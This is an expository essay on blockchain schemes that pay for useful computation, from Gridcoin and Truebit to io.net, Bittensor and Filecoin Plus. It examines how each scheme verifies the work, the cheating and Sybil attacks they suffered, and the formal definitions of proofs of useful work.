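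Gridcoin participants collect their research reward when they add a block, and someone with hardly any coins may wait a very long time to add one. Many newcomers therefore join a pool, which runs their computers under a shared BOINC account and pays them in coins.

### FoldingCoin, Curecoin and Byteball

Two currencies from 2014 paid for Folding@home points in a similar way. FoldingCoin's organisers issued tokens on Bitcoin's chain, while Curecoin had its own chain, secured by hash mining and proof of stake. Both distributed coins in proportion to the points in Folding@home's public statistics, so they depended on its servers just as Gridcoin depends on BOINC's. Because the points include the bonus for speed, a computer four times as fast could earn eight times as many coins.

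Gridcoin's users also held a poll on admitting Folding@home through an adapter. In the forum thread *Gridcoin poll to whitelist Folding@Home (via adapter)*, one volunteer suggested preparing a standard reply about coins, because people kept asking on Folding@home's forum why they had not received their money.

Another currency, Byteball, paid for work on World Community Grid to attract new users. People with many machines became a problem, and the organisers reduced rewards for anyone with more than 40 devices. In a message that poppageek (2018) passed on in *Byteball.org Team*, they admitted that this had been "ineffective" and announced a second rule change. One likely reason the reduction failed is that someone with 200 devices could register them under five names.

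### Collecting the reward for someone else's work

In 2016 Grothe and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum carried out the first security analysis of Gridcoin and found two critical flaws. BOINC publicly identifies each volunteer by a code computed from their email address and a secret number. To prove that they owned a code, Gridcoin participants included the address and number in their blocks in disguised form, but anyone with a copy of the chain could undo the disguise. The researchers recovered the email addresses of all 2,709 participants who had claimed research rewards.

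The second, more serious flaw let an attacker who had a volunteer's address and secret number add a block in the volunteer's name and have the research reward paid to the attacker's own account. The researchers tested this on themselves, with one machine that worked for SETI@home and another that did no scientific work. Over about three weeks, the second machine used the first's credentials to add nine blocks, all of which the network accepted, and collected 72.4 coins. Nobody could tell whether others had already done the same, because honest participants also sometimes change their payment addresses.

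Primecoin prevents this kind of theft by tying each prime chain to a block. A BOINC result is not tied to a block or a payment address, so Gridcoin's developers had to add that connection separately, and they got it wrong.

The researchers proposed that each participant register a public key for their BOINC code and sign every block with the matching secret key. They told the maintainers in September 2016. The maintainers adopted a version of the idea, but their software did not check that a signature belonged to the current block, so an attacker could copy an old one. Attackers could still steal rewards when the paper came out in August 2017. Other Gridcoin developers then contacted the researchers, who expected the next release to contain a fix.

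### What project administrators made of it

Paying for credit also created problems for the scientists, who had not asked for it. PrimeGrid's administrators argued that money would attract cheats, who would ruin the science, according to a statement of their position that a volunteer reposted in *Demonetization of BOINC credit for PrimeGrid Project*. If someone fakes the residue for a prime, the project misses it and may keep searching for years. According to replies in the thread, PrimeGrid had asked Gridcoin to remove it from the approved list.

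In October 2018 Goetz, one of PrimeGrid's administrators, asked its volunteers whether to ban Gridcoin. He was annoyed about the server load, but his main objection was that people had constantly tried to steal credit even when it was worthless. "Imagine how much worse that problem gets when credit is worth actual money," he wrote. A volunteer, pschoefer, pointed out that the usual punishment, taking back a cheater's credit as PrimeGrid did in 2013, would also stop working because PrimeGrid cannot take back coins.

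Volunteers on the other side replied that the project already checked sieving results twice, and that Gridcoin's members had helped to expose cheating at another project, Collatz. Goetz found no strong majority either way and concluded that PrimeGrid probably would not ban Gridcoin. He also withdrew and apologised for a claim that dishonest projects could steal from Gridcoin, after its developers showed him the safeguards against this.

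The poll also raised a problem unrelated to cheating. Even when scientists set the tasks, it can be unclear whether they need more of a particular one. PrimeGrid gave the most credit for one of its sieving tasks, and many people who wanted coins ran that task. Several volunteers thought the sieving was already far ahead of the prime tests it was meant to prepare for. One reply in *Demonetization of BOINC credit for PrimeGrid Project* accused PrimeGrid of continuing it only to keep volunteers who cared about points. Others insisted it was still useful, and Goetz explained that pools ran sieving tasks partly to avoid overworking their members' computers. A Gridcoin developer wrote that his side had always assumed the projects had concrete work they wanted done, and that if they did not, Gridcoin should perhaps drop them.

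QuChemPedIA, a smaller chemistry project at the University of Angers, had a different experience. Da Mota (2020), who ran it, announced in *Credits and Gridcoin* on 30 January that he had suspended a volunteer for two weeks and removed their credit for obvious cheating. In the same post, he said he was not yet ready to join Gridcoin's list because he could not guarantee a steady supply of tasks, his server was struggling, and coins would increase the incentive to cheat. He could have required more matching answers for each task, but he considered that a waste of resources.

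Two days later Da Mota corrected himself. The volunteer had been stockpiling tasks, and the credit system had then awarded a badly wrong amount. Da Mota disliked stockpiling because it left fewer tasks for others, but BOINC projects generally tolerate it. He apologised publicly, said he would lift the suspension and agreed with the volunteer on a reasonable amount of credit. He stressed that he had never blamed Gridcoin, one of whose developers had advised him to check results more strictly. By then he had written and tested a system with fixed credit and a quorum, despite his earlier objection to the resources it would require.

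QuChemPedIA did not pay volunteers, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of money. It does show how easily an administrator can mistake a measurement fault for dishonesty. When credit is worth money, such a mistake deprives an honest volunteer of income.

### Did the coins bring in more science?

Gridcoin's supporters say it helps people afford contributions they could not otherwise make. One volunteer in Goetz's thread had never heard of BOINC before Gridcoin, and doubted he would have contributed much without it, given the price of electricity where he lived. *Incentivising BOINC*, an essay by a long-standing participant, presents the currency as a way to keep people in volunteer computing when newer technologies might draw them away. The author wanted to support the currency, so he did not sell his rewards immediately.

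By October 2016, Gridcoin's team had contributed about 5% of all the work ever done on BOINC, according to Grothe and colleagues. But this figure includes people who would have taken part anyway. Goetz saw no evidence that Gridcoin had brought PrimeGrid additional volunteers, since most of its members there had already been PrimeGrid users. In the same thread, pschoefer reported that, according to one member, Gridcoin's most successful recruitment campaign had been an advertisement on BOINCstats, whose visitors were almost all volunteers already. Anderson found that the number of BOINC volunteers had gradually declined over the years. The available evidence shows more clearly that Gridcoin rewarded wanted work than that it produced additional work, though the coins could have slowed the decline or led existing volunteers to run their computers for longer.

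Gridcoin later addressed some of the complaints. In August 2019 Owens (2019), in *BOINC teams, help Gridcoin test scalability of the Gridcoin team requirement removal*, invited other teams to help test a version that would let people earn coins without leaving their own team. Gridcoin was still operating in August 2025, when QuadMed (2025), in *NF@H greylisted on Gridcoin*, asked NumberFields@Home, a mathematics project at Arizona State University, why Gridcoin had greylisted it for the past five days. The project's statistics were still online, and users suspected that its server had blocked Gridcoin's scraper. A network setting could therefore stop scientific work from earning coins even though the work continued.

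### Taking the server's word for it

Even an honest scraper can only pass on a project's statistics and cannot verify them. Each project's server determines which results are valid and how much credit they earn, and Grothe and colleagues note that outsiders cannot see how it does so. A dishonest administrator could award credit to an accomplice who had done no work. Gridcoin's formula limits the damage, since the accomplice can take coins only from others on the same project, but Gridcoin users cannot detect the fraud from the chain.

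The servers also have to be secure against outsiders. In 2025 Compass Security's *Vulnerabilities in BOINC Server* disclosed several flaws in the server software, including SQL injections, which can let an attacker read or change a database. The company did not report that anyone had used the flaws to create credit.

In principle, Gridcoin's users could check the science themselves. Grothe and colleagues estimated what this would take for SETI@home alone, which sent out about 1.9 million tasks a day of roughly 350 kilobytes each. Storing the tasks and results on the chain would add about 668 gigabytes a day to every participant's copy. (They give 667,635 gigabytes, a thousand times too high.) Participants would also have to repeat the computations to check the results, which would leave the volunteers' computers less time for new computations.

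Gridcoin rewards work that scientists have chosen, but its users have to trust the scientists' servers for evidence that somebody did it. Primecoin's users can check every chain of primes for themselves, though hardly anyone wants the chains. Relying on the servers may be reasonable for a few dozen research projects that have reputations to protect and that users can discuss and vote on one at a time, but it would not work for a market in which any stranger can order a computation.

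## Compute marketplaces from 2015: who checks the job, and who checks the checker

Someone who pays for a computation presumably wants the result, so a compute marketplace can let buyers decide what is useful. It doesn't need a class of problems worth solving in general, as Primecoin did, or scientists to choose the tasks, as Gridcoin does. The network only has to check that the worker delivered what the buyer ordered.

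Ethereum, a blockchain that launched in 2015, made compute marketplaces practical. It stores small programs called smart contracts alongside payments, and a smart contract can hold a buyer's money until the worker meets some condition. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) report in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* that Golem, a planned market for outsourced computing, raised 820,000 of Ethereum's coins, then worth about $8.6 million, in one morning in November 2016. New markets were still appearing in September 2026, when Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* described two young companies that send AI jobs to home computers. It also described an established company, Salad, that lists more than 60,000 active consumer graphics cards a day.

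The difficult part was setting the condition for releasing the money. Every Ethereum miner repeated every program on the chain, so the whole network could process no more than a typical smartphone. The miners therefore could not check a large job by redoing it. Someone else had to check it, and that person needed a reason to do it properly.

### Nobody pays the checker

Ethereum had this problem even with its own small programs. It used proof of work at the time, and the miner who added a block collected the fees for the programs in it. The other miners were supposed to run the same programs without pay to check the results. Checking made them fall behind in the race for the next block, but if they skipped it, they risked building on a block that everyone else would reject.

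Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) argued in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* that rational miners have good reason to accept blocks they have not checked, a problem they called the verifier's dilemma. The temptation to skip the check grows with the amount of computation in a block. Teutsch and Reitwießner see an early case in the temporary split of Bitcoin's blockchain on 4 July 2015. Five years later, Ethereum still paid its miners nothing for verification, as Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier’s Dilemma*.

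The dilemma is sharper in a marketplace, because checking a job can take as much work as doing it. Paying a flat fee for each check does not help, since a checker who approves everything without looking collects the same fee. Paying only for errors found does not help much either, because if nearly all workers are honest, a diligent checker can go months without finding an error, and so without pay, and will eventually stop checking.

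### Settling a dispute by running one step

Truebit, designed by Teutsch and Reitwießner, is a smart contract that uses Ethereum's miners only to judge disputes. A worker posts an answer, and anyone who has put down a deposit may challenge it. If nobody does, the worker gets paid.

If someone disputes a result, both sides run the computation and record the complete state of the machine after every step. Their records match at the start, because the program and its input are public, but differ at the end, so there must be a first step where they diverge. The two sides can find it by repeatedly halving the range of steps they search.

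In a job of 16 steps, for example, the worker publishes a fingerprint of the machine's state after step 8, and the challenger agrees with it, so the error must lie in steps 9 to 16. They disagree about step 12, which leaves steps 9 to 12. They agree about step 10 but not about step 11. After these four rounds, only step 11 is in dispute, and the miners run it themselves, starting from the state after step 10 that both sides accept.

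Each doubling of the job adds only one round, so a computation of 2^30 steps, or about a billion, takes 30 rounds. If the worker posts 1,024 intermediate fingerprints in every round, three rounds are enough, but each round puts more data on the chain. The fingerprints use a structure called a Merkle tree, which lets the worker reveal a small part of the machine's memory and prove that it belongs to the whole, so the miners never have to load the rest. Whoever misses a deadline loses the dispute.

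The method works only if honest computers agree exactly after every step. The kind of rounding differences that BOINC tolerates would look like fraud. Truebit avoids them by running every job on a simulated processor that behaves the same way on every machine.

Teutsch and Reitwießner credit the idea of the game mainly to Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, who had devised it for a customer hiring several cloud companies, at least one of them honest. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) had already suggested adapting a version of it to Bitcoin, so that miners could challenge blocks containing invalid payments. Truebit's designers did not want to rely on even one honest participant, because they doubted that anyone in a large public network would keep checking strangers' work out of loyalty.

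### How much checking is enough

Deposits can deter cheating without anyone checking every job. Suppose someone checks each job with probability q, and a worker who cheats saves s in computing costs but loses a deposit of D if caught.

With probability 1 − q nobody looks, and the cheat ends up s better off than an honest worker. With probability q the cheat loses the deposit, and also forfeits a payment that is worth at least as much as the saving, so the cheat ends up at least D worse off. On average, cheating therefore gains at most (1 − q)s − qD, and honesty pays if

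qD > (1 − q)s

Suppose a job pays $10, a worker can save $8 by making up the answer, and the deposit is $200. If 5% of jobs are checked, a cheater gains an average of 0.95 × $8 = $7.60 per job and loses 0.05 × $200 = $10, for a net loss of $2.40. At 1%, the cheater gains $7.92 and loses $2, so cheating is profitable. Cheating breaks even when the share of jobs checked is s/(s + D), where s is the saving and D is the deposit. Here that is 8/208, or one job in 26. A network that can check only one job in a hundred needs a deposit of more than $792 to make cheating unprofitable.

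This low cost assumes that the network can set q, but in an open market q depends on whether checkers expect to make a profit. Suppose a check costs $8 and a checker who exposes a cheat receives half of the $200 deposit. Checking then pays only if more than 8% of jobs are wrong. If fewer are wrong, checkers lose money and drop out, and once they check fewer than one job in 26, workers start cheating again. This simple model is in equilibrium only when 8% of the answers are wrong.

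If the deposit rises while the checker's bounty stays at $100, cheating stays at 8%, but fewer checks are needed to hold it there. Raising the bounty reduces cheating, but never to zero, because checkers who depend on bounties for their income earn nothing when there is no cheating to find.

### Planted errors

Truebit therefore makes the worker submit a wrong answer in about one job in a thousand, chosen at random, and pays a jackpot to any checker who reports it. In the example above, a jackpot of more than $8,000 covers the average cost of checking even if every worker is honest.

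Checkers must not be able to guess which jobs contain a planted error, and workers must not be able to choose those jobs. Before the job starts, the worker commits to a secret random number by publishing its hash. After doing the computation, the worker publishes the hashes of two answers, one correct and one incorrect. The hash of the next Ethereum block, together with the secret number, then determines whether the worker has to put forward the wrong answer. Checkers don't know the secret number, so they have to commit to a challenge before they can tell whether the error was planted. If it was, the worker reveals the correct answer afterwards, so the buyer still gets it.

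People could also try to win the jackpots without checking anything. In Teutsch and Reitwießner's example, the deposit is 10 ether (Ethereum's currency) and the expected jackpot is 1,000. Someone could submit a false answer, challenge it under another name and come out 990 ahead, so the deposit must always exceed the expected jackpot. A checker also can't gain by reporting the same error under several names, because if k names report it, each receives the jackpot divided by 2^(k−1). Two names together receive the same total as one, and three receive only three quarters of it.

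An attacker can exploit this last rule by reporting a planted error under a hundred names. That reduces everyone's jackpot to almost nothing and may drive other checkers away before the attacker submits a false answer that matters. Truebit's defence is to have checkers pick jobs at random and decide whether to stay based on the number of competing deposits, not on recent winnings. With an average of five honest checkers per job, the chance that no honest checker picks a given job is below e^−5, or about 0.7%.

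All this makes the system expensive. Buyers fund the jackpots through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 500% to 5,000% of the job's computing cost. A $10 job would carry a tax of $50 to $500. BOINC's double-checking is far cheaper, but it relies on a trusted server.

*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposed returning to something like BOINC's method. Several workers do the same job, and each submits a fingerprint of the machine's state at every step, with the worker's own secret mixed in. A worker who copied someone else's answer would not have this fingerprint. Truebit's own plans have also changed, and its technology report (Truebit, 2024) emphasised "transcripts", which record what code ran, when, and with what inputs and results.

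Truebit provides what Demirel calls job binding, because an accepted answer is the answer to the buyer's own job. But it requires a job with exactly one right answer and a buyer who will pay several times the job's cost. The marketplaces that grew large in the 2020s mostly checked something easier to verify.

### io.net: paying for graphics cards that did not exist

io.net is a network for renting graphics cards, or GPUs, which do most of the world's AI computing. To attract suppliers before it had many customers, it promised them coins for making cards available, whether or not anybody rented them. The measure of benefit was therefore a working GPU, and the network recognised one by the signals that it sent.

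People soon learned to send the signals without having a GPU. io.net's reward programme opened in March 2024, and in late April its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, announced that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. CryptoRank's *Io.net CEO Details Recent Sybil Attack and New Security Measures* adds that the company at first mistook the surge in connections for normal growth because the cards seemed to be reporting properly.

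After a security update, the number of active connections to io.net fell from 600,000 to 10,000, according to ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件*. Genuine suppliers who had not yet restarted and updated their software also dropped out, so the fall doesn't show how many connections were fake. That same week, io.net's chief strategy officer defended the network by saying that it served tens of thousands of compute hours per month. Ten thousand cards running all month provide 7.2 million hours. If he meant GPU hours, customers were using less than 2% of even the remaining capacity.

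The company's fix was a hash puzzle, the kind of computation that useful work was meant to replace. According to io.net's *Proof of Work*, every device now has to solve one every hour. A second test checks the device's memory, because a cheaper card may compute hashes at a similar speed. The whole procedure can take up to 15 minutes of each hour. It resembles the test that Douceur considered in 2002, but it works better here because io.net wants to count hardware rather than people.

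From 25 June 2024, io.net paid its rewards hourly, with 95% going to GPUs and 5% to CPUs. Its *Block Rewards* page lists conditions including five hours of uninterrupted operation and a deposit in the network's coin. On 5 July the company excluded all AMD Threadripper processors after reports that people were trying to sneak them into the programme.

These measures make it harder to register a fake GPU, but a real one can still collect rewards while idle. *The Incentive Dynamic Engine (IDE)*, io.net's 2026 paper on its new reward system, concedes that the old schedule had "disconnected token emission from real network activity". The new system tracks the ratio of customers' payments to what the network owes its suppliers. When payments exceed the amount owed, the network destroys some of its coins, and when they fall short, it draws on reserves.

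The amount owed, though, is still the number of active GPUs multiplied by a target income per GPU. If 1,000 cards are active at a target of 50 cents an hour, the network owes $500 an hour. If customers pay only $400, the ratio is 0.8 and the reserves supply the other $100. The paper reports a simulation in which demand fell by 55% and suppliers' returns stayed stable. It presents this as evidence of resilience, but the result also means that the reserves were paying for cards nobody was renting.

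The new system started in June 2026. In a press release that The Defiant carried as *io.net to Burn Up to 12M Tokens as Network Closes $8M Deal*, io.net announced an $8 million contract with a business customer and said it processes more than 4 billion words or word fragments of AI text per day. So io.net does have demand, and its accounts now show how much of the suppliers' income comes from that demand.

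### Bittensor: validators who copied the answers

Bittensor, which launched in 2021, tries to measure the quality of a card's work directly, which checking that the card exists does not do. It consists of many separate competitions called subnets, each for a particular kind of AI-related work. Validators send tasks to the workers and score the results by rules the subnet's owner has written. The scores determine how the network divides its new coins among the workers. Workers receive 41% of a subnet's new coins, validators another 41% and the owner 18%.

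A dishonest validator could give high scores to its own workers, so the network caps each worker's scores at the highest level supported by validators with at least half of the stake (the coins that validators and their backers have committed). Suppose four validators hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the stake and give a worker scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.60, respectively. Validators with 60% of the stake gave scores of 0.11 or more, but those who gave 0.12 or more hold only 40%. The network therefore cuts the 0.60 to 0.11, and the validator that gave it loses part of its reward for departing from the consensus.

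This protects workers from a small group of corrupt validators, but it rewards validators for agreeing with each other, which they can do without evaluating the work. Validators' scores were public, so a validator could read everyone else's and submit something close to the consensus. Honest validators test different samples and get slightly different results, so a copier could match the consensus better than they did and earn at least as much. This is the verifier's dilemma again, but here a validator who skips the check can also appear unusually accurate.

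Bittensor's developers responded by having validators submit encrypted scores, which the network reveals only after a delay, so a copier has to work from old scores. This hurts copiers if the workers' relative performance has changed since then. In a subnet where the same workers stay on top for weeks, week-old scores are nearly as good as current ones. A subnet could increase the penalty for copying by making its competition less stable, but customers generally prefer suppliers of consistent quality.

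Truebit's planted errors would immediately catch a checker who copied others' results, but they depend on somebody knowing the right answer in advance. Much of the work on Bittensor has no right answer, only better and worse ones, and the validators' consensus is the only standard available.

In 2025 Bittensor also changed how it divides new coins between subnets, which its largest validators had previously decided by vote. In February it gave each subnet its own token and began to allocate new coins according to the tokens' market prices. Later that year it switched to allocating them by the net flow of investors' money into each subnet. Both methods draw on the judgement of many more people than the vote did. But an investor may buy a subnet's token only because they expect its price to rise, without being a customer for anything its workers produce.

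### Filecoin Plus: people who certify usefulness

Filecoin rents out disk space, not computation, but it has tried more ways of identifying real demand than any of the computing networks. Its storage providers prove cryptographically that they are keeping the data they promised to store. These proofs cannot show that the data are useful to anyone, since random numbers pass as easily as medical records.

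In 2020 Filecoin therefore introduced Filecoin Plus, which left the question to human reviewers. According to Filecoin's *Verified deals*, these reviewers, called allocators, ask customers who they are and what they want to store, and give those they trust an allowance called DataCap. When a customer uses DataCap for a storage deal, the data count ten times as much as other data towards the provider's share of the network's rewards. The provider must also put up ten times the collateral, and pays ten times the penalty for losing the data.

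The multiplier moves coins from providers without approved data to providers with it, but doesn't increase the total reward. *Daybreak* (Reiers, 2026), a proposal to abolish the multiplier, reports that the network held 2.17 exbibytes of data (an exbibyte is about a million tebibytes), which counted as 18.5 after the multiplier. About 84% of the data must therefore have been approved. At that level, a provider with approved data earned only 17% more than the average for the same disk space, while a provider without any earned 88% less. Providers therefore needed approval more to stay in business than to earn a premium for finding useful data.

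The extra rewards also distorted the price of storage. Coinbase's *Filecoin FIL Dissecting Storage Market Incentives* found that they allowed providers to charge customers almost nothing, and typically zero. When storage is free, a customer's order is no longer evidence that the customer values it, so judging usefulness is left entirely to the allocators.

The allocators could not handle this checking. *Daybreak* cites community analyses estimating that a substantial portion of the approved data might not be retrievable, and notes that total storage had fallen from about 17 exbibytes in mid-2022. The fall is weak evidence against the programme, since low coin prices also drove providers away. But one developer in the discussion wrote that "in many cases there is little real service being delivered" behind the approved storage, although the network was paying for it. A defender of the programme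 answered that new customers got their data onto the network in about a week on average, and that some allocators had automated the process. This addressed complaints about delay more than doubts about the data.

Filecoin's administrators had been tightening the rules for some time. Filecoin Foundation's *How FIDL Is Enhancing Transparency and Accountability in Fil+* describes automated reports on whether customers could retrieve their data and whether a provider depended on a single source of deals. By the end of 2025, allocators were being scored too. Filecoin Foundation's *Fil+ December 2025 Monthly Update* (2025) told them to test downloads, prevent customers from hoarding DataCap, and confirm that customers were paying, preferably by asking for an on-chain record of payment. It also reports that one allocator was refused more DataCap because the evidence did not support it. The programme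 thus had to check the allocators, who were themselves checkers, and had begun to treat payment as evidence of usefulness.

In July 2026 Filecoin's developers proposed ending certification. Filecoin's *Solstice* (2026) says that the programme had created opportunities for gaming, and that approval had become a weak signal of useful data. Every provider would get the full reward for new storage without review. A separate share of the rewards, initially 5%, would go to services that bring in paying customers, in proportion to the payments they process. This share could grow by five percentage points a quarter, up to half of all rewards, if payments reached set targets. Otherwise the network would destroy the difference.

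*Filecoin Network 2026 Overview & Update* (Chan, 2026) reported in early September that the community had accepted the plan and that the plan was awaiting inclusion in a software upgrade. However, Filecoin TLDR's *FIPs Hub*, an undated list of proposals on the same website, lists it as "Last Call".

### When the network adds its own reward

All three networks pay workers more than customers do, which weakens the original argument for a marketplace. A payment is good evidence of demand only if the buyer gives up the money, and a buyer who is also the seller keeps it.

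To see when self-dealing is profitable, let c be the cost of doing a job, f the fees that neither buyer nor worker gets back, and R the reward that the network adds. The price drops out of the calculation, because the self-dealer both pays and receives it, and what remains is a profit of

R − f − c

Buyers who place fake orders with themselves always lose money if the network adds no reward. But if a job costs $4, the fees are $1 and the network adds $6, each fake order earns $1. Truebit avoids this problem because a buyer who floods the system with pointless jobs pays more in tax than they can expect to win in jackpots.

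Better checking does not catch self-dealers, because they do the job correctly. Even if q is 100% and D is a million dollars in the deterrence inequality, the fake order passes every check.

A low price for honest work is some warning that self-dealing may be profitable. An honest worker breaks even at a price of c + f − R, while a self-dealer's profit is R − c − f. Self-dealing therefore becomes profitable exactly when the break-even price falls below zero, where an honest worker could afford to pay customers for their orders. Filecoin's typical price of zero is close to that point. Self-dealing may become profitable even sooner, because invented data cost less to obtain, move and prepare than a real customer's archive.

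The public record doesn't show how much of Filecoin's approved storage was self-dealing. Filecoin has acknowledged gaming but hasn't said how much occurred, and a provider who stores junk for a fictitious customer leaves much the same traces as one who stores a real customer's data badly. The requirement to document payments suggests that administrators took self-dealing seriously, but a self-dealer can make a real payment and document it.

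Fake orders can sometimes pay even without a subsidy, if they move the market price. *Prooφ*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, studies an auction for zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. Anyone can check the work quickly because the product is itself a proof. The auction selects the cheapest workers and pays each of them the price asked by the cheapest worker it leaves out.

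In one example, eight customers offer 10, 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 1 and 1 for one proof each. One worker can make four proofs at no cost, another can make two at a cost of 1 each, and the last can make two at a cost of 10 each. The auction selects only the first worker and pays 1 per proof, for a total of 4. If this worker secretly adds three orders of its own at 10 each, there are enough high offers for the auction to select the second worker too. The cheapest worker left out now asks for 10, so the auction pays 10 per proof. The first worker receives 40 for its four proofs and pays at most 30 for its own orders, leaving it with at least 10 instead of 4.

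The trick depends on knowing the other offers, and it could lose money if those offers were different. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend sealed bids, but they accept that no such measure stops all the workers from colluding.

Filecoin's new plan is meant to solve the problem by rewarding payments, but the rewards could exceed the payments. Chan puts customers' on-chain payments at a yearly rate of $59,327 at the end of August 2026, up from $663 in January. Block rewards come to about 21.7 million of Filecoin's coins a year, so the initial 5% would be nearly 1.1 million coins. If a coin is worth more than about 5.5 cents, the network would pay the services more for attracting those payments than the customers had paid. A service that also controlled a customer and a storage provider could then make a profit by sending money in a circle, and Demirel proves that when pseudonyms are free,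 no one can distinguish such payments from real ones using only the network's own receipts.

The plan guards against this by admitting only registered services. It would launch with just one, and two groups of key holders must approve any addition. People would again decide whose demand is real, but they would judge only a handful of companies, whereas Filecoin Plus required people to judge every customer. The developers hope to eventually let anyone register.

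## Formal definitions from 2017: who chooses the problem

The designers of these currencies and markets all had some idea of useful work, but none had defined it precisely enough to prove that a design achieved it. *Proofs of Useful Work* (Ball, Rosen and colleagues, 2017) proposed a mathematical definition and a scheme that satisfied it. Komargodski and Weinstein know of no earlier formal treatment. In 2018 Ball and colleagues withdrew the claim that their scheme was useful, because anonymous reviewers had pointed out that a trivial scheme also satisfied the definition.

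### Disguising a problem as random numbers

Pashayev's *Reducing Computational Waste* sets out the definition as four algorithms. One turns a problem into a challenge, another solves the challenge, and a third checks the solution. Any proof of work needs these three. The fourth, Recon, quickly computes the answer to the original problem from the worker's response. The scheme must also be hard, meaning that nobody can pass the check with much less computation than the honest method takes.

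One of the problems that Ball and colleagues used is orthogonal vectors. Suppose a hospital has a list of surgeons and a list of anaesthetists. Next to each name is a row of digits, with a 1 for each day that person is on holiday and a 0 for every other day. The hospital wants to know whether any surgeon and anaesthetist are never away on the same day. With n people on each list, the obvious method compares all n² pairs, and computer scientists conjecture that no method is much faster in the worst case.

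This hospital's lists may be easy, though. If one surgeon never takes a holiday, the answer is obvious. Ball and colleagues therefore replaced the question with a formula. For a surgeon's row u and an anaesthetist's row v, it multiplies the terms 1 − u₁v₁, 1 − u₂v₂ and so on, one for each day. If both people are away on the same day, that day's term is 0 and so is the product. Otherwise the product is 1. The sum of the products for all pairs is the number of suitable pairs.

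The formula also accepts numbers other than 0 and 1, so the lists can be disguised. The scheme picks a random number for each digit and makes disguised versions of the lists by adding that number to the digit once, twice, three times and so on. It requires the value of the formula for each version. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime, so each version looks random on its own. Because the formula is a polynomial, enough of these values determine its value for the original lists.

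The smallest case has one surgeon, one anaesthetist and one day. The surgeon is away (1) and the anaesthetist is not (0), so the formula gives 1 − 1 × 0 = 1, meaning there is one suitable pair. Let the prime be 7 and the random numbers be 3 and 5. Adding them once, twice and three times to (1, 0) gives (4, 5), (7, 10) and (10, 15), which leave remainders (4, 5), (0, 3) and (3, 1) when divided by 7. The formula's values for these, also taken as remainders, are 2, 1 and 5. For a polynomial of degree two, the original value is three times the first value, minus three times the second, plus the third. This gives 6 − 3 + 5 = 8, which leaves remainder 1, the correct answer.

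A worker who picks an easy problem gains very little, because the computation uses random-looking numbers. Ball and colleagues proved that if the worst-case conjecture is true, evaluating the formula on random inputs is hard on average, and that doing many evaluations together saves no work.

But the disguise adds a lot of work. With two lists and d days, the worker must compute 2d + 1 values, and each takes about as much work as answering the hospital's question directly. For 400 days, that is 801 computations instead of one. Fitzi and colleagues add that the scheme does not suit an open currency, because the time needed to complete a challenge does not vary, so the fastest miner would keep winning.

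The definition also doesn't specify who supplies the problem, and later papers describe this differently. According to Komargodski and Weinstein, Ball and colleagues called their scheme useful because the miner could choose the instance. *Proofs of Useless Work* (2020) criticizes both Primecoin and Ball and colleagues' scheme because the system dictates the problems. It argues that users must be able to upload their own problems, so that miners compete to solve them for profit.

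### A job followed by a puzzle

In the trivial scheme, a worker does a job and then separately solves a hash puzzle. In Komargodski and Weinstein's version, the worker completes a job that takes t steps, then tries c × t hashes, each with a 1 in t chance of success. If c is 3, the chance that at least one hash succeeds is about 95%. The verifier checks a single hash, so the scheme works for any job, including jobs whose answers nobody can check.

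Nothing connects the job to the puzzle, so a worker who skips the job and only computes hashes has the same chance of a reward. If c is 1, this cheat does half as much computation as an honest worker. If c is 9, the cheat does only a tenth less, but nine-tenths of the honest worker's computation is hashing. If c is 0.1, hashing adds only 10% to the job's computation, but the cheat does just an eleventh of the honest worker's computation.

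A constant overhead is therefore easy to achieve and worthless. Someone who runs a weather forecast and then mines Bitcoin separately has a constant overhead too. Ball and colleagues could not have excluded the trivial scheme by capping the overhead, because their own scheme's overhead was far larger.

Komargodski and Weinstein proposed a stricter standard, which their matrix multiplication protocol is meant to satisfy. The overhead must shrink towards zero as a share of the job as jobs get larger, and nobody with the same amount of computation may have a noticeably better chance of a reward than an honest worker. In their introduction, they also require economic value, meaning that someone is willing to pay for the result. But their formal definition covers only efficiency, correctness and hardness, so a worker who multiplies random matrices can satisfy it.

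### Easy problems and unwanted ones

Primecoin had already faced the dilemma of who should supply the problem. Workers can exploit instances they choose themselves, but randomly drawn instances may have answers that nobody wants.

Random instances do not fully prevent workers from being selective, either. Merlina and colleagues describe a miner with a quick method that solves only some instances. The miner can get a new instance by rearranging the payments in its block, so it may do best to try the quick method on many instances and abandon those it fails to solve, a practice cryptographers call grinding.

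Ofelimos, which Fitzi and colleagues presented in 2022, lets customers choose the problem but randomises how miners search for a solution. Customers post optimisation problems with payment. Miners earn rewards for performing search steps, whether or not they find the best solution, so posting a problem with a known solution does not help anyone add blocks faster.

### How Ofelimos searches

A local search starts with one candidate solution and repeatedly makes small changes to it. Fitzi and colleagues give the example of WalkSAT, a method for setting switches so that they satisfy a list of conditions, such as "A is on or B is off". WalkSAT starts with arbitrary settings, picks a failed condition at random and flips one of its switches. If possible, it chooses a switch that will not break any condition that currently holds. Otherwise, it sometimes picks the switch that breaks the fewest conditions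 and sometimes a random one.

Ofelimos uses a version that Fitzi and colleagues call doubly parallel local search. A miner takes a published candidate, makes many short runs from it with different random choices, and keeps the best result. Meanwhile, other miners do the same, possibly from other candidates. A miner who finds a block publishes their best result in it, and anyone can continue from that result.

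Each run comes between two hash tests. Before the run, the miner hashes its block with different nonces until the result falls below a target, as in Bitcoin. This provides the seed for the run's random choices. After the run, the miner hashes the outcome once and may publish a block if the hash is low enough, so it cannot know whether it has won until the run is finished. It attaches a short cryptographic proof that it did the run correctly, so verifiers do not have to repeat the run.

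The second test also lets the network publish results often without adding blocks to the chain too quickly. A miner with a moderately low hash can publish its search result in a minor block, which the network treats much like a payment, but the miner needs a very low hash to extend the chain.

The first test prevents grinding. If a run takes at most as much computation as a million hashes, Ofelimos sets the first target so that one hash in a million succeeds. A miner who discards a seed must then compute about a million more hashes to get another, so it has no reason to skip the run.

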